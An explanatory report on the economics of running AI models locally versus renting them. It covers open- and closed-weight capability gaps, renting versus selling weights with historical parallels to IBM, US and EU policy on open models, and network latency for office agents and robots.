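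Moonshot released Kimi K2, which had about a trillion weights, in July 2025, and the company's leading model nearly tripled in size within a year. Users' hardware has not kept up. NVIDIA's top consumer card in 2025 was the RTX 5090, with 32 gigabytes of memory, and it was still the top card in December 2026.

In 2025, Epoch AI worked out how large a model such a card can hold:

Memory needed = weights + stored context + overhead

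The card has about 30 gibibytes of memory, in the binary units Epoch used. Epoch allowed 2 gibibytes for overhead and 6.6 for a context of 8,000 tokens, and assumed 0.54 bytes per weight. This leaves room for about 40 billion weights. But the context and the weights share the same memory. Epoch estimated that 20,000 tokens of context would need about 15 gibibytes, which would reduce the limit to roughly 25 billion weights. Agents often need far more context than that, which leaves even less room for the model.

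At that time, Epoch found that the best models that could run on a single consumer graphics card matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index and 12.4 months on LMArena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. That estimate is more than a year old and relied heavily on exam questions and short conversations. Epoch also warned that developers were more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. Working as an agent for hours without losing track of the task is a harder test for a small model.

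### Which tasks need the best model?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can handle. It records how long skilled people take over each task and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time, known as its 50% time horizon. Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that open models' horizons trail those of closed models by about 4.4 months. Closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months, so the difference in task length is:

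Closed horizon ÷ open horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. By this formula, the best open model at the time would have had a horizon of about seven hours. Mozilla concludes that the choice between open and closed models matters only for tasks of roughly 8 to 12 hours, because both can do shorter tasks and neither can do longer ones. But half the runs fail at a model's 50% horizon, and success falls gradually as tasks get longer. A closed model can therefore be worth renting for a four-hour task if it fails less often and failures are expensive. Newer models also have longer horizons, so the 8-to-12-hour range is already out of date, although the ratio between open and closed horizons may still hold.

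Mozilla also calculates that open models' horizons double every 3.9 months, faster than those of closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up with closed models in about 11 months. But Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified, and developers of open models may find it harder to overtake closed models than to follow them.

The gap also depends on the kind of work. Mozilla's September edition gives these comparisons, most of which come from the developers' own tests:

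| Test | What the model has to do | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete tasks by typing commands | GPT-5.6 Sol: 88.8 | Kimi K3: 88.3 |
| FrontierSWE | Fix real software problems | Claude Fable 5: 86.6 | Kimi K3: 81.2 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Produce professional work for grading | Claude Fable 5: 92 Elo points ahead | Kimi K3 |
| Retrieval from a million tokens | Find several facts in a very long text | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 89% | DeepSeek V4-Pro: 41% |

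Carey (2026) noted in *Mozilla Report* that the best open model had trailed by more than 15 points on Terminal-Bench in Mozilla's July edition. By September the difference was half a point. The lead in professional work is larger than it may look in the table. On the standard Elo scale, a 92-point lead means that Claude Fable 5 would win about 63% of head-to-head comparisons with Kimi K3. The result on long texts also matters for agents, because an agent that has worked for hours must find earlier details in its own record.

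None of the open models in the table fits on a home computer, so Li and colleagues' engineering tests are a better guide to what a small local model can do. The model they tested was much more reliable when it started from an existing simulation than when it had to build one from a written specification.

Small models therefore suit short tasks whose results are easy to check, such as sorting invoices, filling in forms or extracting dates from contracts. A local model that can sort a firm's invoices reliably will still do so after better models are released, because the task doesn't get harder. Frontier models are more useful for long projects with little supervision, very long documents and work in which mistakes are hard to notice.

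Open models' lag behind closed ones also matters when the agent has an opponent. A company that uses an agent to find weaknesses in its own network needs to find them before attackers do, and attackers can use better models too. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Defenders who use only open models don't get that extra time.

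### Renting open weights

Open-weight models can run at home, but much of their use takes place on rented machines. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosts, publishes figures on which models its customers choose. According to Mozilla, eight of its ten most popular models by tokens in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. The investor Tunguz counted the tokens that could be assigned to either open or closed models and found that open models produced 69.1% of them.

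The 69.1% can't be taken as representative of the whole market, because OpenRouter's customers are not typical. The investment firm Activant Capital estimates that the service handles only 5 to 10% of the world's AI tokens and that its usage leans towards start-ups and early experiments. Large companies tend to buy from the big cloud providers, whose traffic is not included in these figures.

When Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, reported serving 25 trillion tokens a day, Activant Capital calculated that this was about nine times OpenRouter's volume. By July 2026, Fireworks was serving 40 trillion a day, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026). Cloutier and colleagues note that this is twice what OpenAI's service for developers was handling at the end of March.

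These counts don't include tokens that people generate on their own machines, so any estimate of the share of open-model use that is rented is rough. The agent in the previous section that worked for two hours a day generated about 0.7 million tokens a day. If 99% of its tokens were input, as in Li and colleagues' logs, it would process about 70 million a day. It would take more than half a million such agents to match Fireworks alone, assuming Fireworks counts input in the same way. Large companies that run their own servers could add much more than households do, but rented use probably still makes up the majority of open-model use.

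More than 95% of Fireworks' tokens come from custom work, such as models that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own data). These customers need open weights because they want to change the model, but they don't need to own chips. Fireworks itself rents much of its computing capacity, so a customer's own version of a model may run on hardware that belongs to a third company.

Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 engineers, found the same preference for renting. More respondents had bought a service to run models (45%) than had bought any other part of their systems, and only 23% had built their own. While 45% used open-weight models, more than nine in ten of those engineers also used closed models.

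### Why fewer open models reach production

Open models are easier to try than to rely on. In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But 51% of those using open models had them in production, meaning in a live product or service, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

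The developers' complaints were mostly about running the models. Mozilla reports that 27% named infrastructure or computing costs, 24% maintenance and updates, and 23% the complexity of deployment. Only 17% thought the models performed too poorly. Security, privacy or compliance concerned 26%, which is surprising because people often choose open models for privacy. A company that runs its own model keeps its data in-house, but it also has to secure the system and satisfy auditors itself.

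Mozilla concludes that the gap comes from tooling, not capability. The survey only partly supports this. Developers who need the strongest model may never have considered an open one for that job, and those who use both can send the hardest tasks to the closed model. Either would keep complaints about performance low, even if performance was why they rented a closed model. Mozilla has also long been committed to open software.

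Among professional developers who use closed models, the share with a model in production was 54% in small businesses and 73% in companies with more than 1,000 employees. Among those who use open models, it was between 53% and 57% regardless of company size. SlashData argues that if a lack of money or expertise were the obstacle, large companies would have overcome it.

Another possibility is that large companies want things that closed providers already sell, such as security certificates and a promise not to keep customers' data. Mozilla lists both among the areas where closed models lead. Better tools would do little for a company whose lawyers want a contract with a supplier. A hosting company can provide that contract and maintenance along with an open model, so large companies have a reason to rent even when they could afford the servers.

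## Why do developers rent out some models and give others away?

Users can own a model only if its developer releases the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI rent out their best models and keep the weights, while Moonshot and Alibaba publish weights and also sell access. Economists worked out much of the case for renting decades ago, for products such as computers and shoe machinery. Their theory explains part of what AI developers do, but it doesn't account for the fact that anyone with a model's weights can copy them.

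### Competing with your own past sales

Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, imagined someone who owned all the land in the United States. After selling some of it at a high price, the owner could make more money by selling the rest for less. Buyers who expected this would refuse to pay the high price. A monopolist that sells a durable product therefore competes with its own later sales, and in Coase's extreme case the price falls to the competitive level.

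Renting removes the temptation, because a monopolist that lowers its rent also loses income from customers who would have paid more. *Durable-Goods Monopolists* (Bulow, 1982) made this argument precise with a two-period model. For example, suppose a developer has the only AI model of its kind, which will be useful for two years and costs nothing to supply. There are 100,000 potential customers, and the amounts they would pay for a year's use are spread evenly from $0 to $100.

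If the developer rents out the model, its best price is $50 a year. Half the customers pay that each year, which brings in $5 million in total.

If the developer sells the model, it would like to charge the same 50,000 customers $100 each for both years. But in the second year it could earn another $625,000 by selling to half of the remaining customers at $25. A customer who values a year's use at $50 and expects this price cut would gain nothing by buying now for $100. Waiting would get them $50 of use for $25, a gain of $25, so they will pay at most $75 now. The developer earns the most by selling to 40,000 people at $90 in the first year and to 30,000 more at $30 in the second. This brings in $4.5 million, 10% less than renting.

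Selling can be better than renting when there are only a few large customers. *Durable Good Monopoly*, a set of lecture notes on Bulow's model, considers two customers, the larger of whom knows that the price won't fall until it has bought. Suppose a year's use is worth $10 million to one bank and $4 million to another. Over two years, the developer can sell to the first for $20 million and then to the second for $4 million, while renting at $10 million a year would bring in only $20 million. Banks and government agencies that want a closed model on their own premises are close to this case, yet developers still seal the weights, so Coase's problem is probably not their main worry.

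### A model that ages in months and can be copied

Unlike land, an AI model can become outdated within months. Suppose that using the model in the example is worth only a fifth as much in the second year because it is outdated. Renting then earns $3 million and selling earns $2.88 million, so selling earns 4% less than renting instead of 10% less.

Wiley, Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1990), in *The Leasing Monopolist*, point out another limit. If new customers keep arriving, a seller has less reason to cut its price, because the cut would also benefit newcomers who would have paid in full. AI developers have had a steady supply of new customers. They also have competitors, so a company that tried to charge a monopoly rent would lose customers.

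Copying reduces the developer's earnings far more. If free copies of the weights reach everyone by the second year, nobody will pay in advance for that year's use. The developer then sells to 50,000 people at $50 and earns half of what it would from renting. If the copies spread within a week, it earns almost nothing.

| Arrangement | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting | 50,000 customers at $50 | 50,000 customers at $50 | $5.0 million |
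| Selling, no copying | 40,000 customers at $90 | 30,000 customers at $30 | $4.5 million |
| Selling, free copies in the second year | 50,000 customers at $50 | None | $2.5 million |

Wiley and colleagues mention only briefly that a company can lease out a machine to make its patents harder to infringe, because the customer has less chance to take it apart. A competitor who took apart a shoe machine still had to build another one, whereas someone who copies a model's weights has the whole product except the hardware to run it.

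Renting can also let a developer charge more for improvements. Suppose its current model is worth $14 a month to a customer, its next one will be worth $16, and a rival's is worth $10. Customers who own the current model will pay only $2 a month for the new one. Customers who rent can't keep the current model, so the developer can charge them up to $6 a month, its whole lead over the rival.

In *Product Durability and Innovations*, Fishman and Rob (1997) use this difference to compare how often companies release new products. When two companies compete, they release products more often if they rent than if they sell, and more often than is best for society, because every release has a fixed cost. A single company releases products at the best pace if it rents and too slowly if it sells. The AI market is closer to the two-company case. Its developers do release models every few months, although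 they might do so anyway while the technology is improving this quickly.

### Charging by use

A company that rents out its product can also measure how much each customer uses it. United Shoe Machinery, which had more than 75% of the American market, refused to sell its most important machines and instead charged a monthly rent plus a fee for every pair of shoes. Wiley and colleagues compare a profitable maker of boots with a maker of sandals that barely breaks even. If United had sold machines cheaply to the sandal maker, that company could have resold them to the boot maker. Leasing let United charge each customer a different amount. The fee per pair also protected customers, who paid less in a bad year.

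Charging by the token works in much the same way. A company whose agents run all night pays more than one that asks a few questions a day, and the developer doesn't need to know what the answers are worth to either. But the developer can't count tokens that people generate on their own machines, so it gives up this income as well when it publishes the weights.

### What happened when IBM had to sell

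IBM is the best-known test of these ideas. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Memorandum in Support of Judgment Termination*, the government alleged in 1952 that IBM leased its punched-card tabulating machines and refused to sell them. By 1955, IBM was doing the same with computers. IBM also charged by use. According to Strickland's *IBM Rental Practice*, the rent for an IBM 1401 computer started at $2,500 a month for 176 hours, and customers read a meter to work out what they owed for extra time.

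In January 1956, IBM settled a U.S. government lawsuit without a trial by accepting a court order called a consent decree. The decree, *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (U.S. Department of Justice, 1956), required IBM to offer its machines for sale on terms not substantially more favorable to IBM than its lease terms. It also required IBM to sell parts to independent repairers and to let customers end a standard lease after a year.

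Most customers went on renting. Coase's theory can explain this, because renting protected them from buying at a high price that later fell. But customers also had simpler reasons to rent, since it spread the cost, gave IBM a reason to keep the machine working and left IBM with the loss when a better machine came out. In 1964, IBM's treasurer suggested refusing to rent out the new System/360 computers so that customers would carry the risk of obsolescence. Competition forced IBM to reject the idea, according to a history that Wiley and colleagues cite. IBM would hardly have considered refusing to rent if renting had mainly been a way to keep prices high.

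Renting also gave IBM influence over its customers. Wiener (2014), in *Mad Dog 21/21*, describes a plan under which a $100,000 machine might rent for $3,000 a month, with $1,200 of that counting towards buying it, up to $50,000. By changing the rent or the purchase price, IBM could encourage customers to keep an old machine, buy it or move to a new one. Wiener argues that IBM lost this influence when it sold off its rented machines between 1981 and 1993, although the sales brought in a lot of cash at first.

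Over time, the decree also gave rise to independent companies that bought IBM's machines and leased them out, as Wiener also reports, and this effect matters more for AI. By the late 1960s, these companies were charging less than IBM, and in 1971 IBM responded with a fixed-term plan that didn't charge for extra hours. Companies that host open models do something similar. Nobody can do this with a closed model, because no law requires OpenAI or Anthropic to sell its weights.

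### From mainframes to PCs and back to the cloud

Computing moved from mainframes to PCs because PCs cost less, a change Ahn expects AI to partly repeat. From the mid-1960s, time-sharing companies rented out access to mainframes over telephone lines for $10 to $20 an hour, and a regular user might pay $300 a month. A PC paid for itself in well under a year, and the time-sharing industry collapsed around 1983 and 1984, according to *The Rise, Fall, and Resurrection of Software as a Service* in Communications of the ACM. Renting later returned as cloud computing, because business systems had become harder to maintain and communication very cheap.

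The same calculation gives a different answer for AI. An RTX 5090 at its original price of $2,000 costs as much as 100 months of OpenAI's $20 monthly plan, and at $5,100 it costs as much as 21 years. For the $100 plan, the figures are 20 months and just over four years. Counting electricity would make all of these periods longer. Subscriptions would have to become much more expensive, or graphics cards much cheaper, before AI repeated what happened in 1983.

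The comparison with PCs has other problems. A PC responded instantly and did much of the work its owner had been paying a time-sharing company for, whereas a single graphics card can run only a much weaker model than the ones for rent. Time-sharing companies saved money mainly by keeping an expensive machine busy, which mattered less once machines were cheap enough to leave idle. AI hosts also save by batching, or processing many requests together, so their costs stay proportionally lower even if hardware prices fall.

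PC owners could also buy the software they needed, because publishers made their money by selling copies. AI developers make most of their money by renting out their models, and they may never offer the best ones any other way. The comparison with PCs holds only if some developers have a reason to give their models' weights away.

### Why give the weights away?

One reason developers give models away is a shortage of computing capacity. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it could not meet demand. It still planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who argues that an open release lets a developer use computing capacity other companies have built. Moonshot could also keep selling its own subscriptions and access to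 the model.

A company that is turning customers away loses little when another host serves them. But those hosts will still compete with Moonshot after it buys more chips. American export controls have limited Chinese developers' access to advanced chips since 2022. Chan thinks this makes open release more attractive to them, though it isn't their only reason. If the shortage ended, Moonshot would have a stronger reason not to release its next model openly.

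Other companies give models away because they sell something that people need to run them. NVIDIA has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open model, Beam, in October 2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that NVIDIA benefits when more people run models on its chips, whoever made the models. Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights but charges companies that run Qwen on its cloud service. Amazon, which released the open model Ergo, also has a large cloud business. These motives should last longer than a shortage of chips, but they don't particularly favour ownership at home. Alibaba and Amazon earn more when customers run an open model on rented servers, while NVIDIA sells chips both to cloud companies and to people who run models at home.

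Developers also want people to build on their models. By August 2026, others had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Engineers who know how Qwen behaves are more likely to choose the next version, and some of them will pay Alibaba to host it.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models how a developer sets its fee and decides how open to be when a customer builds a product on its AI and a rival arrives later. In the model, openness makes the AI easier to adapt, so the customer uses it more and gains experience that makes it harder to leave. But the tools and information that the developer publishes also make it easier to switch to the rival.

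The developer's best strategy depends on how much that experience matters. If it matters little, the customer will leave anyway, so the developer makes the model fully open and charges a high fee while it can. If it matters more, the developer keeps the high fee but makes the model less open so that leaving is harder. If it matters a great deal, the developer lowers the fee to encourage use and can make the model more open again, though not completely.

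This could help explain why developers in similar positions make different choices. But the model assumes that the developer collects a fee every time the customer uses its AI. Developers can't collect that fee when people run free weights on their own machines, so the results apply better to hosted models and paid licences than to a free download of Qwen.

### Why developers stop

Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark, which people could use only through Meta's apps and a service for developers. Xu and colleagues give this as an example of a company changing its approach but don't report Meta's reasons.

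Training costs are a likely reason to rent out a model rather than give it away. A hosting company that downloads a model pays for chips, electricity and staff, but not for training. Competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the model, and the small margins that Erdil found would leave little to pay for training even if the developer got all of them. The more a model costs to train, the more a developer that gives it away needs other income, such as Alibaba's from its cloud service, or investors willing to wait.

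Developers can compromise between renting out a model and giving it away by publishing its weights under a stricter licence. Mistral, a French developer, published the weights of Mistral Large 2 in 2024 for research and non-commercial use, and required businesses to buy a licence to run it themselves. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 was much looser, requiring only that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. Large companies have reason to obey such terms because the developer can sue them, but a developer would struggle to detect someone breaking them at home.

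Developers can also rent out their large models and give away small ones. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence in August 2025 but kept the weights of its flagship models private. Google does much the same, releasing the weights of Gemma and renting out Gemini. The developer loses few sales by giving away a small model, because it won't satisfy customers who need the flagship. This arrangement suits people with a single graphics card, who can run small models. Companies that can afford a server for a large model but can't afford to train one have the most to lose.

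### Learning from a rented model's answers

Even when a model's weights are private, competitors can copy some of its abilities through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Answers that include the model's reasoning are especially useful because they show how it reached the result. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale.

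In October 2026, Anthropic described new defences against this. It stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, which had let them extract the model's reasoning, and it now limits, bans or charges accounts it suspects. CTB with Zhou Zhou report Anthropic's estimate that these measures cut extractable reasoning by 90 to 99%. The company also accepted that it would lose revenue and inconvenience some legitimate customers.

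Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much their models depend on distillation. If they depend on it heavily, defences like these could make open models fall further behind closed ones. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro only weeks after Anthropic's announcement and had probably done most of the training before the announcement, so the models of 2027 will be a better test of the defences. Distillers can move to a less protected service, which is why Anthropic has asked other American providers to adopt similar measures.

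### American policy on open models

As of October 2026, the United States had not banned Chinese open models from general commercial use. It also had not responded to the accusations of distillation by adding the models' developers to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations.

Members of Congress have concentrated on what the government buys. The China FIREWALL Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese AI models or buying software built on them. A Senate proposal for the 2027 defence budget would do the same for the Department of Defense, and names Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot among others. It also covers models made by fine-tuning, compressing or distilling a Chinese one. Neither measure had become law by mid-October.

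These proposals could affect what software companies build, though they would not stop a household from running Qwen. A software company that wants to sell one product to both hospitals and the army would have a reason to avoid Chinese models altogether. Because most of the best open models are Chinese, it might rent a closed American model instead. It could also choose an open American model, if companies such as Amazon and Reflection AI keep releasing them.

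The White House has been less consistent about testing. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government early access to their most capable models for cybersecurity tests. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the plan, who said it would not apply to open models. Eight days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a WIRED report that the government was preparing to include open models once they matched the best closed ones. The PYMNTS article described the earlier exemption as covering American open models.

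Exempting open models from testing before release would give developers a small extra reason to publish weights, since they could avoid a delay. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. The government made Anthropic withdraw two closed models in June, but it could not have withdrawn weights that people had already downloaded. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one of the same ability. The best argument for the exemption was that open models were less capable, and the reported change would address that by requiring tests for only the strongest open models.

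The government's wider strategy doesn't settle the matter. The national security technology strategy that the White House published in August lists AI as a critical technology, but its 24 pages don't mention open weights, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). The White House still had to publish a separate plan for AI.

### The EU's terms for open models

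The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some of its requirements. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. They don't have to do this if they publish information about the model's design and use, and release the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. They must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

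Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't count as open if it limits the number of users, as Llama's does, or bans commercial use. A developer that tightens its licence to earn more money can therefore lose the exemption.

The exemption also doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. A common estimate of training operations is:

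Training operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

Kimi K2 has about 32 billion active weights, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 30% of the Act's threshold of 10^25. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many total weights and may well exceed the threshold. The small models that people run at home are usually far below it, so the Act's heaviest duties fall on models that need a data centre anyway.

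Neither the EU nor the United States requires developers to publish weights. Such a rule would be the closest modern equivalent of IBM's consent decree, but it could backfire in the way Xu and colleagues model. In their model, a developer may charge a low fee at first because customers who gain experience with its AI tend to stay. If the law forces the developer to be fully open, those customers can leave more easily, so it stops trying to keep them and raises its fee immediately. Customers may then do less with the AI than they did before the rule.

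That result can disappear if customers can take their experience with them to another model. Agents may make this easier, at least when the user stores the agent's memory. A bookkeeper whose notes on each client are ordinary files in an OpenClaw folder can give those files to a different model, and would lose only what the bookkeeper had learned about how the old model behaves.

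## Which agents have to run close to their users?

Cost and quality favour renting for most people who want a capable agent, but a rented model is only useful if its answers arrive in time. The distance to the data centre hardly matters in office work, because agents spend most of their time generating tokens. But a robot that has to correct its movements within hundredths of a second can't wait for a distant server, and some machines work in places with no connection.

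### Where the time goes

One step of an agent's work is a call to the model plus any tool calls that follow. With a remote model, a step takes roughly:

Step time = network travel + queue + reading the prompt + (output tokens × time per token) + tools

Data usually takes a fraction of a second to cross a network. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) measured a round trip of about 78 milliseconds between a user's machine and a cloud server. *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge* (Rüb and Gerhards, 2026) estimates 100 to 500 milliseconds for small devices that rely on a cloud model.

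How long a request queues depends on how busy the host is. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) uses a standard formula in which response time is processing time divided by (1 − utilisation). By this formula, a request takes twice as long at 50% utilisation as on an idle machine, and ten times as long at 90%. The high utilisation that makes rented tokens cheap therefore makes customers wait longer. Hosts that batch requests won't follow the formula exactly, but *JS²* (2026) found that queueing replaced token generation as the main delay once enough requests arrived together.

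In *Held While Waiting*, Sreenivasa (2026) logged 3,549 steps by customer-service agents that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon's cloud. Each model call included about 0.9 to 1.2 seconds that did not depend on the length of the reply. That time covers network delay, waiting in the queue and reading the prompt, so the queue was probably short in most calls.

A server can process a prompt quickly if it still has its earlier work on the same conversation in memory. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran agents on a server with two H100 chips and found that this step took 0.36 to 0.51 seconds per request. When too many agents shared the server, their contexts no longer fitted in memory and the server had to process them again. The step then took up to 3.5 seconds, and each agent's generation speed fell from about 30 tokens per second to 10.

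Yuan and colleagues' main tests avoided this overcrowding, and generating tokens took 91 to 98.6% of the model's time. Each request received between 10 and 34 tokens per second, depending on the load. Sreenivasa's agents received about 52 tokens per second, or one every 19 milliseconds.

Tools accounted for 2 to 29% of the total time in Yuan and colleagues' tests, and the share was highest in web-search tasks. Tool speed also varies widely. In the web-browsing tasks that *SPORK* (2026) measured, half of the tool calls took less than 1.2 seconds, but one in twenty took at least 70 seconds.

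### An office agent can wait for the network

Suppose an office agent writing a report generates 3,000 tokens in each step, including its reasoning. The table compares a remote server, running at the speed Sreenivasa measured, with two local options. The first is a pair of Intel PCs that share Llama 3.1 8B over Wi-Fi, which generated 16 tokens per second in *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026). The second is an RTX 5090 running a small model at 100 tokens per second, the speed assumed earlier for a lone agent. The local times leave out reading the prompt, so they are slightly too short.

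| Where the model runs | Time per token | Reply of 10 tokens | Reply of 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote server, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 ms | 1.1 to 1.4 s | 59 s |
| Two office PCs, Llama 3.1 8B | 61 ms | 0.6 s | 183 s |
| RTX 5090, small model | 10 ms | 0.1 s | 30 s |

The remote server overtakes the office PCs after about 30 tokens and finishes the long reply two minutes earlier. Moving that server into the next room would save perhaps a fifth of a second. The PCs are quicker only for very short replies, such as a response to a spoken command to turn off a light.

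The graphics card is faster than the remote server, but it runs a much weaker model, which may need more attempts. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) found that the slowest 5% of requests to some agents took more than six times as long as the median, mainly because the agents kept calling the model and their tools without making progress. A model that gets stuck less often can save far more time than a shorter connection would.

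The amount of reasoning also affects response time more than distance does. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), GPT-5 typically took 0.9 seconds to start answering one set of questions at its lowest reasoning setting and 22 seconds at its highest.

Distance matters in office work if every token has to cross the network. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference* divides a model between the user's machine and a cloud server, so each generation step waits for a round trip. The network took up almost two-thirds of the time, compared with only a tenth for the two Intel PCs, which were in the same place.

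### Moving only the agent software

The part of a split agent that runs on the user's machine does very little computing. Sreenivasa estimates that it takes 5 to 40 milliseconds per step, compared with a typical wait of 2.7 seconds for the model, so almost any computer is fast enough to run that part.

*Nexus* tested whether an agent's speed depends on where its software runs. Its developers ran the same agent loop in a "cloud" container and on a "local" virtual router, while the model, Qwen3-8B, stayed on a remote server. In each run, the agent called the model twice, read a file, opened the settings on an Android device and wrote a result. The developers did this with a small file and a larger one, then repeated the whole experiment. Each row of the table averages four pairs of runs, and a negative difference means the local version was faster.

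| Test | Local | Cloud | Difference | Difference in waiting for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, small file | 21.6 s | 24.1 s | −2.5 s | −3.1 s |
| First experiment, larger file | 23.6 s | 21.5 s | +2.1 s | +2.1 s |
| Second experiment, small file | 18.7 s | 22.6 s | −3.9 s | −3.4 s |
| Second experiment, larger file | 21.2 s | 23.8 s | −2.6 s | −2.7 s |

The local version was faster in three of the four comparisons, but almost entirely because the remote model happened to respond to it sooner. Excluding the time spent waiting for the model, the two versions differed by less than 0.6 seconds, and neither was consistently faster. In twelve other tasks, the local version was faster at summarising expenses and slower at checking inventories and inspecting the Android screen.

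All 56 runs succeeded, so the same agent can work in either place. Sixteen pairs and twelve tasks are too few to detect a small difference in speed. The experiment also can't show the effect of distance, because the "cloud" and the "local device" were on the same PC, or the effect of moving the model.

*Nexus* did find a clear benefit from moving a calculation close to a large file. Processing a 16-megabyte file took about 0.33 seconds on the machine that held it and 0.98 seconds when the other machine had to fetch it first. With a one-kilobyte file, fetching the file was quicker than moving the calculation. So a user whose agent works through large video files or scans all day has a reason to run the agent's software near those files, even if the model is rented.

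### A robot cannot wait

A robot arm that corrects its movement 20 times a second has 50 milliseconds for each correction. A network round trip of 78 milliseconds is too long, however fast the server is. A car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour would cover more than two metres in those 78 milliseconds, and 15 metres during a delay of half a second. The controller that makes these corrections has to be on board.

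A large model may be too slow to control a robot even when it runs locally. *VLA-ULAP* (2026) timed π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, on a workstation graphics card. It took 147.5 milliseconds, long enough for about three corrections, while a much smaller model took 18 milliseconds. The rest of the robot adds further delay. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) measured 33 milliseconds for a camera image to reach the computer, 62 for the model to run and 15 for the robot to start moving, a total of 110 milliseconds without any network delay.

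Robot models partly get around this by producing a chunk, a series of actions that the robot performs before it needs new ones. If the robot stops to wait for each chunk, its speed is:

Actions per second = actions in a chunk ÷ (waiting time + time to perform the chunk)

In *vla.cpp* (2026), a robot arm performed actions in chunks of 25, at 20 actions per second, so each chunk took 1.25 seconds. The arm averaged 17.7 actions per second when it waited 0.11 seconds between chunks, and 5 when it waited 3.65 seconds. The waits differed because the researchers ran the model in four different setups, but a slow network would also delay the arm. Longer chunks would reduce the waiting, but the robot would act on older images. By the end of a 25-action chunk, its information is more than a second out of date, which is fine for a cup on a table but not for a person walking past.

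### A small model on board and a large one in the data centre

Many designs therefore put a small, fast model on the robot and a larger one in a data centre. Google DeepMind built its first Gemini Robotics system this way. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the cloud model responded in under 160 milliseconds, and a smaller part on the robot turned its output into movements. The whole system took about 250 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a set of several actions. Because the actions came in sets, the robot could still perform 50 per second, or about 12 while it waited for the next set.

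The on-board part can also correct for outdated information. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) presents CloudEdgeVLA, a design in which the cloud model works from an old image and sends back information about the task. The robot combines this with its current camera view to choose each action. If a cup has moved since the old image, the robot can still see where it is now.

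Google has since divided the work among more models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that breaks down tasks lasting several minutes and checks the robot's progress. Two separate action models control the robot's movements, and one of them, On-Device 2, can run entirely on the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a newer action model in November.

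Developers can adapt On-Device 2 to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports success rates of up to 76% on one unfamiliar robot and 53% on another, compared with 33% and 7% for the previous version. That is a large improvement, but even at its best the model failed about a quarter of the time. Google also warns that the model has trouble with tasks unlike those in its training and with robots with many joints.

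### When the connection drops

If the connection fails, a robot that gets every chunk of actions from a remote model soon runs out of instructions. The arm in *vla.cpp* would stop within 1.25 seconds. A robot with its own action model could finish the current movement, but without the remote planner it may not be able to determine what to do next.

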